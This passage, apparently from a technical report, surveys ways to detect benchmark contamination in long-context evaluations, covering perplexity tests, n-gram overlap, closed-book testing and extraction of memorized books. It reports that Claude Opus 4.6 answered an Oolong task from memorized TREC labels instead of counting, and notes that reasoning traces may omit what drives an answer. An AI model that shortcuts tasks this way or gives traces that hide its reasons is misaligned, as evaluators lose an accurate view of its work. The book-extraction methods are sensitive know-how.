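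Truncation avoids the long input but discards nearly all of the item. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC to check five mathematics and logic datasets and cut inputs to at most 4,096 tokens. That limit is reasonable for short problems, but it keeps only 4.1% of a 100,000-token item. If the target and the added item shared the limit equally, 2% of the target would remain. If the software kept the first 4,096 tokens of the joined text, an added novel placed first would fill all of them, leaving none of the target.

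The text left after truncation may also be misleading. If a novel is cut to its opening, any question placed after it is lost. A Project Gutenberg text may begin with a standard notice, and seeing the notice in one book helps any model predict it in the next, which would lower the CoDeC score.

Senatorov and colleagues may have run into a similar effect. They redefined the arithmetic symbols in GSM8K's problems and stated the new definitions in each prompt. Four recent models had CoDeC scores between 21% and 78% on the original problems and zero on the new version. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized the original text. But if the scored text included the definitions, the added problem would have shown the model their format, which could explain part of the drop. Zawalski and colleagues found that added labels lower the score even on training data. An auditor should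 therefore remove any instructions that a long-context benchmark repeats in every item.

### PaCoST: rewording each item

*PaCoST* (Zhang, Lin and Wan, 2024) pairs each question with a reworded copy that has the same answer. The tested model answers both versions. In a separate prompt for each answer, the auditor asks the model whether the answer is correct and records the probability the model gives to "Yes". A paired t-test then checks whether this probability is higher on average for the benchmark's original questions than for the reworded ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination.

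After two 7-billion-parameter models were fine-tuned on the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, the test gave p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.0002 on those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 on 400 questions the models had not seen. The test still worked with 100 questions. Because the fine-tuning exposure was recent and concentrated, the result may not carry over to a question that appeared only once in a model's pretraining data.

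Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models on six well-known benchmarks. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about three. Nobody could check these results against the training data. A bad rewording can also lower a model's confidence without any contamination, and human annotators rejected about one in ten rewordings in a sample. However, the models known to be uncontaminated produced no false alarms, which suggests that this effect was small for short questions.

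For a long-context item, an auditor can check for memory of the question by rewording it and leaving the document unchanged. But exposure can raise the model's confidence only a little when the model already has the document. The same problem limits tests that use the log-likelihood of a leaked answer.

Testing for exposure to the novel itself would require a reworded copy of the whole book that keeps every fact, clue and relationship and is no easier or harder to follow. If a writer or model reworded the book in 500 passages of 200 tokens and got each one right 99.9% of the time, 39% of the rewritten books would contain at least one error. An error matters if it affects the answer. Even if the rewrite has no errors, a model that remembers the plot may be equally confident about both versions, and the test would then fail to detect that it had trained on the novel.

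### The cost of long items

The table compares how much reading each test requires for 500 items. It assumes 25 shuffles in shards of 50 for the ordering test, five added items for CoDeC, and reworded questions with unchanged documents for PaCoST. It leaves out overlap between sliding windows and the small amount of work needed to reword the questions.

| Test | Longest text, 200-token items | Longest text, 100,000-token items | Total reading, 200-token items | Total reading, 100,000-token items |
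|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering test | 10,000 tokens | 5 million | 2.6 million | 1.3 billion |
| CoDeC | 400 tokens | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 550 million |
| PaCoST | 200 tokens | 100,000 | 0.4 million | 200 million |

Some published settings would take far more compute. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) used 768 shuffles per shard on 5,000 items. With 100,000-token items, the model would have to process about 385 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as in the OLMo 2 training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated.

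Auditors could reduce the computation these tests need. For the ordering test, they could score only the text around each join, although the power of such a test is unknown. CoDeC gave stable scores with as few as 100 short items, and using 100 items would cut its total to 110 million tokens. For PaCoST, auditors could process each document once and reuse the result for both versions of the question. None of these changes would reduce the work of rewriting the documents themselves. Rewriting 500 novels would produce 50 million tokens of new text, which somebody would have to check for errors.

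## Searching for overlap and asking the model to reproduce the text

Auditors use the tests described so far to infer contamination from small shifts in probability. They can also look for the text itself, by searching the training data for the benchmark's wording or by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. Both approaches work best on text about a paragraph long. On a novel, the usual overlap thresholds no longer indicate the same thing, and exact reproduction is far less likely.

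### Overlap thresholds on long items

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. In an overlap search, the auditor checks which of a test item's n-grams also occur in the training data. Some auditors flag an item if a single long n-gram (often n = 13) matches, while others flag it only if the matches make up a large enough share of the item.

The single-match rule produces false alarms on long documents. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 13-token sequences in an unseen text also occurs in a large corpus, because it comes from an idiom, a quotation or a standard notice. A 200-token exam question contains 188 such sequences, so it has about a 2% chance of a match. A 100,000-token novel contains 99,988, so it should have about ten matches. If matches are independent, only about one unseen novel in 22,000 would have none.

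A percentage rule can miss a leaked question when the entry is long. *Infini-gram mini* takes the 50-character substring that starts at each word of an entry and calculates the percentage of these substrings that occur in a corpus. An entry is "clean" below 20%, "dirty" from 80% and "suspicious" in between. A 75,000-word novel (about 100,000 tokens) has about 75,000 substrings, and a 45-word question and answer adds about 36. If the corpus contains the question and answer word for word but none of the novel, 0.05% of the substrings match and the entry counts as clean. It would still count as clean if the corpus also contained 14,000 words of the novel.

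Searching for the question and answer separately solves this problem, since a complete leak then scores 100%. For the novel, the position of the matches is more informative than their number. Ten matches scattered through the book are probably stock phrases, while hundreds in a row suggest that the corpus contains a copied passage.

The search also requires an exact match, including capitalization. Project Gutenberg's plain-text files break lines after roughly 70 characters, so about 70% of the 50-character substrings in a novel contain a line break. If the training data holds the same novel with its lines joined, those substrings will not match, and a complete copy could score only 30% unless the auditor first standardizes the line breaks.

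### One field per benchmark

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* is a public web page that reports the percentage of dirty entries for 24 core benchmarks in several large text collections. The system searches for one field per benchmark, which is the question in question-answering datasets and the passage in datasets that involve reading one. The developers leave out answers because they can be as short as a number or a multiple-choice option.

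This choice determines what the percentages mean. The monitor lists 40.1% of SQuAD's entries as dirty in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training collection. The SQuAD search covers the passages, so this figure measures source exposure and does not show whether the questions leaked. For GSM8K, the 74.2% rate in one 2025 web crawl is for the questions. The crawls listed just before and after it had rates of 0.7% and 7.3%, so a low rate in one crawl does not show that a model trained on several is uncontaminated.

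The same limit applies to long-context benchmarks. SWE-bench, which asks models to fix bugs in whole code repositories, has rates of 0.0% to 0.2%. These rates are probably for the bug reports, since the repositories are public on GitHub.

Many long-context questions are also very short. "Who burned the letter addressed to Clara?" has 41 characters, so it contains no 50-character substring. One of the tool's reported false positives is "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appears in an unrelated dialogue, so the tool apparently searches for such short questions whole.

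An auditor can read the matching documents to check whether the answer leaked too. When the developers had a language model sort the dirty entries found in DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format and 10.9% appeared without any answer. However, the index is inefficient at finding documents that contain two given strings, so an auditor cannot quickly search for a question together with its answer.

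### Completion and sampling tests

Four published tests examine what a model writes when prompted with part of a test item.

| Test | What the model receives | What it generates | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided completion | The dataset's name and portion, and an opening segment of random length | One completion of up to 500 tokens | One exact or two near-exact matches among ten items |
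| SaMIA | The first half of the text | Ten samples, with a length limit of 1,024 tokens | The share of the second half's words that appear in the samples |
| N-gram coverage | The first half of the text | 50 or 100 samples, each about as long as the second half | The share of the second half covered by matching word sequences |
| CDD | The question | The model's most likely answer and 50 random samples, compared over at most 100 tokens | Samples nearly identical to the most likely answer |

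Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) introduced guided completion in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They had GPT-4 judge whether each completion matched the original, and its verdicts agreed with human experts' for 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset portion. The experts also judged from the completions, so this agreement does not show that the verdicts were right about the training data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets provided a better check. The model then reproduced at least one training example from each dataset exactly.

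*Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced SaMIA. On WikiMIA, SaMIA's AUROC for OPT-6.7B rose from 0.55 on 32-word texts to 0.80 on 256-word texts, although Chen, Han and Miyao found a slightly negative correlation with length. The 256-word group contained only 82 texts, so the margin of error is about ±0.09, and WikiMIA's members and non-members also differ in date.

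*N-gram coverage* is based only on matching sequences of words. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.91 for three GPT-3.5 models on 512-word book snippets. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.94 on the same snippets. On the harder version of WikiMIA, n-gram coverage scored 0.55 for a version of GPT-4o and 0.64 for LLaMA-65B.

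Neither half-text method suits a whole novel. The first half would take up 50,000 tokens, and SaMIA's samples could cover at most 2% of the second half. Generating 100 full-length continuations, as in the n-gram coverage experiments on books, would use about 10 million input and output tokens for one novel. The second half also reuses names and phrases from the first, so any capable model would produce some overlap. An auditor would have to apply these methods to short passages instead.

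CDD does not need the original text. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained on an answer will produce it repeatedly, even when its output is sampled at random. CDD counts a sample as close if editing at most 5% of the tokens would turn it into the model's most likely answer, which means at most five edits for a 100-token answer. It flags the item if more than 1% of samples are close, so one close sample in 50 is enough. On 2,224 test cases built from fine-tuned models, its accuracy was about 0.71.

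This rule would fail on most long-context questions because their answers are short. For a five-token answer, a 5% threshold allows no edits, so a sample is close only if it is identical. If a model reads the novel and answers "her brother" 80% of the time, about 80% of its samples would be identical. CDD would report contamination even though the model had found the answer in the document.

### Exact reproduction and length

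If a model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, its chance of generating 50 tokens exactly is 0.99^50, or 0.61. For 1,000 tokens, it is 0.00004. To have an even chance of reproducing a 100,000-token novel, the model would need an average probability of about 99.9993% per token.

This calculation assumes that the probability stays constant and that the model samples its output at random. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured what happens when neither assumption holds. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions of 15 to 1,949 tokens. Each model's score was the share of problems for which it generated a correct final answer.

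For most models, the loss on the correct solution fell as the solution went on:

L_t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here L_t is the loss on token t when all earlier tokens are correct, E is the level at which the loss settles, A is the excess at the start, and α controls how quickly that excess shrinks. Adding up the losses over T tokens gives the approximate probability of generating the whole solution:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

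Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. The parameter values below are illustrative, and 100,000 tokens is far beyond the lengths they tested.

| Regime | Parameters | 50 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence (E above 0) | E = 0.01, A = 0 | 0.61 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| Brittle memorization (E near 0, α at most 1) | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.002 | practically 0 |
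| Deterministic lock-in (E near 0, α above 1) | E = 0, A = 0.1, α = 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The constant 99% illustrates the first regime. In lock-in, the model becomes certain faster than the risk of an error accumulates, so a long text is almost as easy to reproduce as a short one.

The regime also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so it never misses one with a probability of 99%. For heavily contaminated models at low temperatures, the length of the solution had almost no effect on the score. With 316 copies in training, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

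An auditor looking for exact reproduction should therefore use a low temperature. Even so, lock-in required heavy repetition. With ten or fewer copies, scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models, and they rose sharply only at around 100. The experiments used small models and a single benchmark, so the number of copies needed may be quite different when a large model is tested on a novel.

### Memorized books

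The best evidence on long documents comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, about ten characters at a time. At each position, they calculated the probability that the model, prompted with the first 50 tokens, would continue with exactly the next 50. This required the model's token probabilities but no sampling.

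They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation.

Most models had memorized little of most books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. At a stricter threshold of 1%, its coverage was 91%, compared with 25% for Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, although the training data of all three included Books3. At the same threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the novel *Sandman Slim* was only 0.4%.

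Memorization also varied within books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of the essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* but could not reproduce a stretch of roughly 45,000 characters, even with 800-token prompts. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions, which contain widely quoted lines. Longer prompts raised Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the book from about 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800.

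An auditor who tries only a few passages can easily miss memorization of this kind. If a fraction c of passages can be extracted, the chance that extraction fails on all m randomly chosen passages is (1 − c)^m. The table uses each book's coverage as c.

| Book and model | Coverage | Chance that 10 passages all fail | Passages needed for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Alchemist*, Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
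| *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B | 12.5% | 26% | 23 |
| *The Alchemist*, DeepSeek V1 67B | 3.9% | 67% | 76 |
| A book with 0.4% coverage | 0.4% | 96% | about 750 |

The real numbers would be worse because coverage counts a character if any of the overlapping windows succeeds, and a single random window succeeds less often. An auditor who sees only text might also need about 1,000 attempts to generate a continuation with a probability of 0.1%. Choosing famous passages would raise the success rate but weaken the evidence, because a model can learn them from other sources. Phi 4's training data did not include whole copyrighted books, yet it reproduced parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power* where the author quotes the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

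At the other extreme, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a deterministic method that keeps several likely continuations at each step. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, with up to 3,000 tokens of its own earlier output as context. The researchers had to insert the chapter headings because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter. The output's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. A model can therefore reproduce a book-length text, but this was one of the most thoroughly memorized books in the study.

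### Contamination without reproduction

A model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) tested CDD on Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters after fine-tuning them on three math and code benchmarks. Sela varied the number of copies of each leaked item and how much of the model the training could change. The table shows CDD's detection accuracy for the largest model on GSM8K after three passes through the data, where guessing would give 0.50.

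| Fine-tuning method | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter (0.2% of parameters) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Small adapter | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Larger adapter (6% of parameters) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Larger adapter | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Whole model | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whole model | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With one copy, CDD did no better than guessing even when perplexity identified every leaked item. The model had learned from the items, but its sampled answers still varied. Across all three benchmarks, CDD's accuracy exceeded 0.55 in only 7 of 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity. Sela chose the best threshold for every method after seeing the results, so a bad threshold does not explain CDD's failure.

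These were small, fine-tuned models, and larger ones generally memorize more. But Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar gap after pretraining. A single copy of the MATH test set in the pretraining data noticeably lowered the loss on its solutions, while scores for generated answers barely changed until the data contained many more copies.

### Calibration against unseen text

A capable model can also reproduce text it wasn't trained on by guessing a predictable continuation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with 50-token excerpts from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model always chose its most likely next token.

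| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | False-positive rate from unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. At 50 tokens, guessing explains almost none of the matches, but the model reproduced less than 1% of the passages it had trained on.

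The length requirement is a problem for benchmark questions. A model given half of a typical NarrativeQA question has only about five tokens left to produce, so a few exact completions would be weak evidence that it had seen the questions in training. The auditor would need to test many questions and compare the model's success rate with its rate on newly written questions about the same books.

For whole books, Cooper and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and compared each book with a control, a later book by the same author. They first removed quotations of older works from each control, such as lines from Poe's "The Raven" in the one for *The Hunger Games*. They then set the threshold for memorization at the highest probability of any remaining 50-token continuation in the control. The thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21, far below the 0.1% used in the earlier study.

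By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. An auditor who could see only the model's output would therefore miss most of the memorized text. However, each threshold is based on a single comparison book and has no known false-positive rate. If the suspect book is more predictable than the comparison book, some passages could exceed the threshold without having been memorized.

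An old novel has no such companion, so Cooper and colleagues suggest calibrating against other unseen books of the same genre or general English prose, though this supports a weaker claim.

### What a success and a failure show

The Wikipedia figures give a rough estimate of how much evidence one attempt provides. If the model reproduces a random 50-token passage, the odds that the passage was in its training data rise by a factor of about 18 (0.74/0.04). If it fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.993, so even ten independent failures would reduce them by only 7%. The numbers would be different for another model or a famous novel, but success is likely to remain much stronger evidence than failure wherever most training text cannot be extracted.

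If a model reproduces a distinctive passage that was not in its prompt, it trained on that passage or a near copy. Long-context evaluations normally include the document in the prompt, and a model can repeat it from there without having trained on it. When asked to repeat a text in the prompt, the chat version of OLMo 2 32B did so equally often for texts it had and had not seen in training. Even when the passage was not in the prompt, reproducing it does not show that the model trained on the rest of the novel, since the passage may have come from a review or an anthology.

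A model's failure to reproduce a novel is more informative if the same model can reproduce other, similarly famous novels that were in its training data. Otherwise, it may have failed because the prompt was too short, the passage was not memorized, or a commercial model's filters blocked copyrighted text. Golchin and Surdeanu suspected such filters when GPT-4 did not produce the opening entries of any dataset they tried. A model may also have learned a novel's plot and be able to answer questions about it without being able to reproduce the wording.

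## Asking the questions with the document withheld

In a closed-book test, the auditor asks a benchmark's questions without supplying the documents. The test measures how much of its score a model can get without them, regardless of what was in its training data. It works on closed models and takes little compute, since the model processes a ten-token question instead of a 100,000-token input.

### Two summaries of the result

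For LongBench, Bai and colleagues subtracted a model's score without the documents from its score with them, and they suggest the difference as an indicator of long-context understanding. A model that scores 70% with the documents and 45% without them has a difference of 25 points.

The other summary removes lucky guesses from the closed-book score:

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the closed-book score and c is the score from blind guessing, which is 0.25 with four options. The formula assumes that the model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, so that s = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the corrected score. For example, a closed-book score of 55% on four-option questions gives a corrected score of 40%.

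Real models also have partial knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that could always rule out two wrong options but never knew the answer would score 50%, and the formula would give the share of answers it knew as one third. When a model writes its own answers, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is usually close to zero, so the correction changes little.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

The table shows closed-book results from four benchmarks, in order of date.

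| Benchmark | Model | Without the document | With the document | Difference | Corrected closed-book score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench, HotpotQA (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31.7 | 51.6 | 19.9 | does not apply |
| LongBench, NarrativeQA (2023) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.7 | 23.6 | 18.9 | does not apply |
| NovelQA, multiple choice (2024) | GPT-4 | 60.9% | 71.8% | 10.9 | 47.9% |
| NovelQA, written answers (2024) | GPT-4 | 34.3% | 46.9% | 12.6 | about 34% |
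| LongBench v2 (2024) | Qwen2.5-72B | 30.0% | 39.4% | 9.4 | 6.7% |
| LongBench v2 (2024) | GPT-4o | 33.1% | 50.1% | 17.0 | 10.8% |
| SagaScale (January 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4% | 79.6% | 69.2 | about 10% |

The LongBench figures are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned about 60% of its HotpotQA score without seeing either article, compared with 20% of its NarrativeQA score without the story. Bai and colleagues attribute the high closed-book scores on the Wikipedia datasets to Wikipedia's frequent use in training.

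SagaScale's closed-book scores are low partly because its developers filtered the questions. They generated 11,584 questions, asked four models to answer them from memory, and deleted every question that any of the four got right. This step accounted for most of the deletions, and 1,124 questions remained. OpenAI's o1 had the highest closed-book score on the remaining questions, at 11.7%. Because of this filtering, and because the two benchmarks use different answer formats, the drop from NovelQA's 61% to SagaScale's 12% does not show that newer models remember less about novels.

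Each model used as a filter had failed every remaining question once, but when *SagaScale* tested these models again, they scored between 4.0% and 10.4%. Answers vary between runs, and the grading may too. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, one attempt has a 50% chance of catching that question, and five independent attempts have a 97% chance. All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so stronger models released since then may be able to answer more of the questions from memory.

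Ranking models by how much the document raises their scores can also be misleading. On NovelQA's multiple-choice questions, having the novel raised GPT-4's score by 10.9 points and that of InternLM2-Chat-20B, a much weaker open model, by 16.1. With the novel, GPT-4 still scored 22.6 points higher than the open model. GPT-4 gained less partly because it had less room to improve. Without the novel, it missed only 39% of the questions, while the open model missed 67%. As a share of the points each model could have gained, the increases were 28% for GPT-4 and 24% for the open model, which puts GPT-4 ahead.

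A small difference between the scores with and without the document may also mean that the model never received most of the text. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 7B scored 25.5 without the articles and 25.4 with them. The average input was over 9,000 words long, but the model's window held only about 4,000 tokens, so most of the text had to be cut. A similar problem occurred on NovelQA, where the average novel is longer than GPT-4's 128,000-token window.

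### Whether 30% differs from chance

For LongBench v2, Bai and colleagues describe closed-book scores of 25% to 30% as comparable to random guessing. The benchmark has 503 four-option questions, so the standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 503) = 0.0193

or 1.93 percentage points. A score of 30.0% is 2.6 standard errors above 25%, and a blind guesser would do this well less than 1% of the time. Even the chance that at least one of five guessers would reach 30% is only about 3%, which matters because the researchers tested five models. So 30% does differ from a chance level of 25%. Its margin of error is about four points either way, which means that the corrected score could be anywhere from 1% to 12%.

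But 25% may be the wrong chance level. The correct answer is C for about 30% of the questions and A for only 19%. A model that always chose C would score about 30% without knowing anything, and language models often favour particular option letters. GPT-4o's 33.1% is 4.2 standard errors above 25% but only 1.5 above 30%. An auditor can remove this ambiguity by asking each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, so that any fixed preference for a letter results in a score of exactly 25%.

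The overall score also hides differences between tasks. GPT-4o scored 40.0% on the 175 questions about single documents, such as novels, academic papers and financial reports. This is well above both possible chance levels and gives a corrected score of 20% if c is 0.25. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen some of the documents in training.

On the 33 questions about tables and other structured data, two models each answered only two correctly, or 6.1%. Random guessing would score that low about one time in 200. Most likely, the models often declined to choose an option when the table was missing, and the scoring counted this as a wrong answer.

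Scoring refusals as wrong can make the corrected score understate how much a model knows. Suppose a model knows the answers to 10% of the questions, refuses to answer 20% and guesses on the other 70%. It scores 27.5%, and the corrected score is 3.3% instead of 10%. The auditor should either require a choice for every question or give each refusal the 0.25 points that a guess would score on average.

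### What a high score shows

A high closed-book score shows that a model can answer many of the questions without reading the documents, which can happen for several reasons. The model may have trained on a document or a summary of it, or on the benchmark's questions and answers. General knowledge may also make an answer easy to guess, for example when a question asks who sheltered a fugitive in a nineteenth-century novel and one of the options is a priest. The wording of the options may also give the answer away. Further closed-book tests can help separate these causes.

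| Possible cause | Additional test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the options | Show the options without the question or title | A score above chance |
| General knowledge or predictable answers | Ask similar questions about novels the model cannot have seen | A score above chance on those novels |
| Item exposure | Ask new questions of the same kind about the same novels | A lower score on the new questions |
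| Exposure to the novel or a summary | Ask the same new questions | A score as high as on the old questions, and higher than for unseen novels |

Item exposure is unlikely to explain GPT-4's 61% on NovelQA. The annotators wrote the questions for the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues kept the test answers private. They also tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 beforehand and designed question templates around the models' weaknesses, including gaps in their memory of novels. They attribute the high score to the models' training on well-known books.

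Differences in style may have given away some of the correct options, because people wrote them and GPT-4 generated the three wrong options for each question. The written-answer test has no options, and GPT-4 still answered 34.3% correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since about a fifth of NovelQA's questions ask how many times something happens, and a guess of "once" or "twice" will sometimes be right.

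A model's score on similar questions about unseen novels is a better baseline than one in four, because it includes correct answers from general knowledge and good guessing. If GPT-4 had scored 35% on such questions, using 0.35 in place of c would reduce its corrected score from 48% to 40%. Researchers have not published this baseline for NovelQA. The 48% figure therefore corrects only for random guessing and probably overestimates what GPT-4 remembered about these books.

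LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, distinguishes leaked items from broad prior knowledge. The distinction matters to an auditor checking whether a developer trained on a test. It matters much less for judging long-context ability, because a correct answer from either source doesn't show that the model found it in the document. Broad prior knowledge is the more persistent problem, because keeping the answers private, as NovelQA did, does not remove it.

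### What a low score shows

A model may get a low closed-book score on a document it remembers if the prompt doesn't identify the document. For example, a model could know a novel very well and still fail to answer "Who burned the letter addressed to Clara?", because many novels have a Clara. The LongBench test supplied only the questions, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 4.7 on NarrativeQA may understate what it remembered. The prompts for NovelQA and SagaScale included the novel's title. An auditor should include both the title and the author.

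Karpinska and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, arguing that even imperfect memory can affect what a model writes. A model that trained on the source text may fail a closed-book test but still benefit from that training once the text is in the prompt. The closed-book test would then miss some of the inflation in the benchmark score.

Having seen a document in training may help a model answer a question about it, even if the model fails when the document is withheld. The question alone may be too weak a cue for the model to recall who burned a letter in a novel, but the chapter in which the letter arrives might prompt the memory. The model may also remember the outline of the plot, which would help it find the right passage among hundreds of pages. Or it may already have learned that two names belong to the same character, so it no longer has to work this out from scattered clues.

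There is some evidence that a passage can call up a model's knowledge of the book it came from. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from ∞Bench's novels, in which the main names had been replaced, and the model recognized the original novels and identified the changes. This does not show that the knowledge improved the model's answers.

Karpinska and colleagues tested six commercial models on a collection of mostly new novels. With the whole book in the prompt, the models had to judge pairs of claims, one true and one false. They judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction. The researchers suggest that models can use prior knowledge when a book is set in the real world. But the collection also includes four classics, among them *Little Women* and *The Great Gatsby*, which would all count as historical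 fiction under the paper's definition. The models had probably trained on those books, so some of the higher accuracy on historical fiction may come from memory of the texts. The claims may also have been harder for some genres than for others.

The objection is especially strong for benchmarks that delete every question a model can answer from memory. Memory alone was not enough to answer the remaining questions, but partial memory could still help when the document is present.

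### How to measure the hidden help

An experiment could measure this help by controlling which novels a model has seen. Researchers would need unpublished novels, with questions that nobody had put online. They would randomly divide the novels into two groups and train a separate copy of a model on the text of each group, so that only one copy had seen any given novel. Both copies would answer every question twice, once with the novel and once without it.

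Each copy would have been trained on half the novels, so any general effect of the extra training would cancel out. The illustrative results below are what we would expect if the objection were correct.

| | Without the novel | With the novel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that had not seen the novel | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| Copy that had seen the novel | 27% | 68% | 41 points |
| Effect of exposure | 2 points | 8 points | 6 points |

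In this example, a closed-book test would show almost no sign of exposure, since 27% is close to chance on four-option questions, but exposure would still add eight points to the benchmark score. If an auditor subtracted the closed-book score and took the difference as a measure of long-context ability, the copy exposed to the novel would wrongly appear six points better at reading.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that seeing the novel turned 14% of answers from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, for a net gain of eight percentage points. With 1,000 questions about 50 novels, and a correlation of 0.1 between questions about the same novel, the gain would be about 3.4 standard errors. With 200 questions about ten novels, it would be only 1.5, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

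Researchers could repeat the experiment with summaries in place of full novels, or with different numbers of copies in the training data. They would also need to vary how much other training followed the novels, because the effect of exposure fades and testing right after exposure would tend to overstate how much it helps.

An auditor of a closed model cannot run this experiment. The nearest substitute is to compare the model's open-book scores on famous novels with its scores on unpublished ones, using the same kind of questions, although the two groups of books may again differ in difficulty.

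### Claude Opus 4.6 on Oolong

A case from February 2026 shows how memory can help when the text is in the prompt. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) compared their own coding agent, Volt, with Anthropic's Claude Code on Oolong, a benchmark of reasoning over long inputs. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with inputs of up to a million tokens.

The test used the part of Oolong built from TREC, an old public dataset of questions sorted by type. Oolong gives the model a long list of these entries without their labels and asks about totals, such as which type is most common. The model is supposed to classify the entries and then count them. Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning trace, the text it generated while working towards an answer, showed it recognizing the underlying data and answering from memory.

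An ordinary closed-book test would probably not have revealed this. Without the list, a model cannot identify which entries Oolong's developers selected, so it cannot give their total even if it has memorized every label in TREC. The memorized labels help only when the entries are in the prompt. Karpinska and colleagues warned about this pattern, although here the model had memorized labels from a dataset rather than the plot of a novel.

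If a reasoning trace showed that the model had relied on its memory of the dataset, Ehrlich and Blackman could exclude that task from the results. They could not do this for outputs without traces, because a correct total looks the same whether the model counted the entries or remembered their labels.

Excluding tasks that a system answered from memory can make a comparison unfair if only one system provides traces. Suppose two systems each answer 20 of 100 tasks from memory, all correctly, and get 60% of the other 80 right by reading the document. Both score 68%. If an auditor removes the 20 tasks only for the system with traces, its score falls to 60% while the other stays at 68%. Removing the same tasks for both systems is fairer, but the system without traces may have answered different tasks from memory, and those would remain.

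Reading traces can also miss cases. A model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer. It might classify an entry correctly because it remembers the label, while its trace gives only a plausible reason. Some commercial services provide a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and the summary may omit the part where the model recognizes the material. With long inputs, the traces may be so long that a reader overlooks a single remark.

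An auditor can also exclude a task by mistake. A model may name the dataset in its trace and still classify and count every entry, but an auditor who searched only for the word "TREC" would exclude that task. The auditor has to check whether the trace contains the intermediate classifications and whether the final total follows from them.

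## Changing the question or the document

Memory can raise a model's score even when the document is in the prompt, and a closed-book test misses this. An auditor can test for it with counterfactual rewriting, which changes a fact in the supplied document so that the answer the model may remember becomes wrong. If the model still gives the old answer, it is probably not relying on the document.

In the novel about Clara's letter, the auditor could edit the text so that her uncle, rather than her brother, burns the letter. The auditor would then supply the edited novel and ask, "Who burned the letter addressed to Clara?"

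| Answer | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
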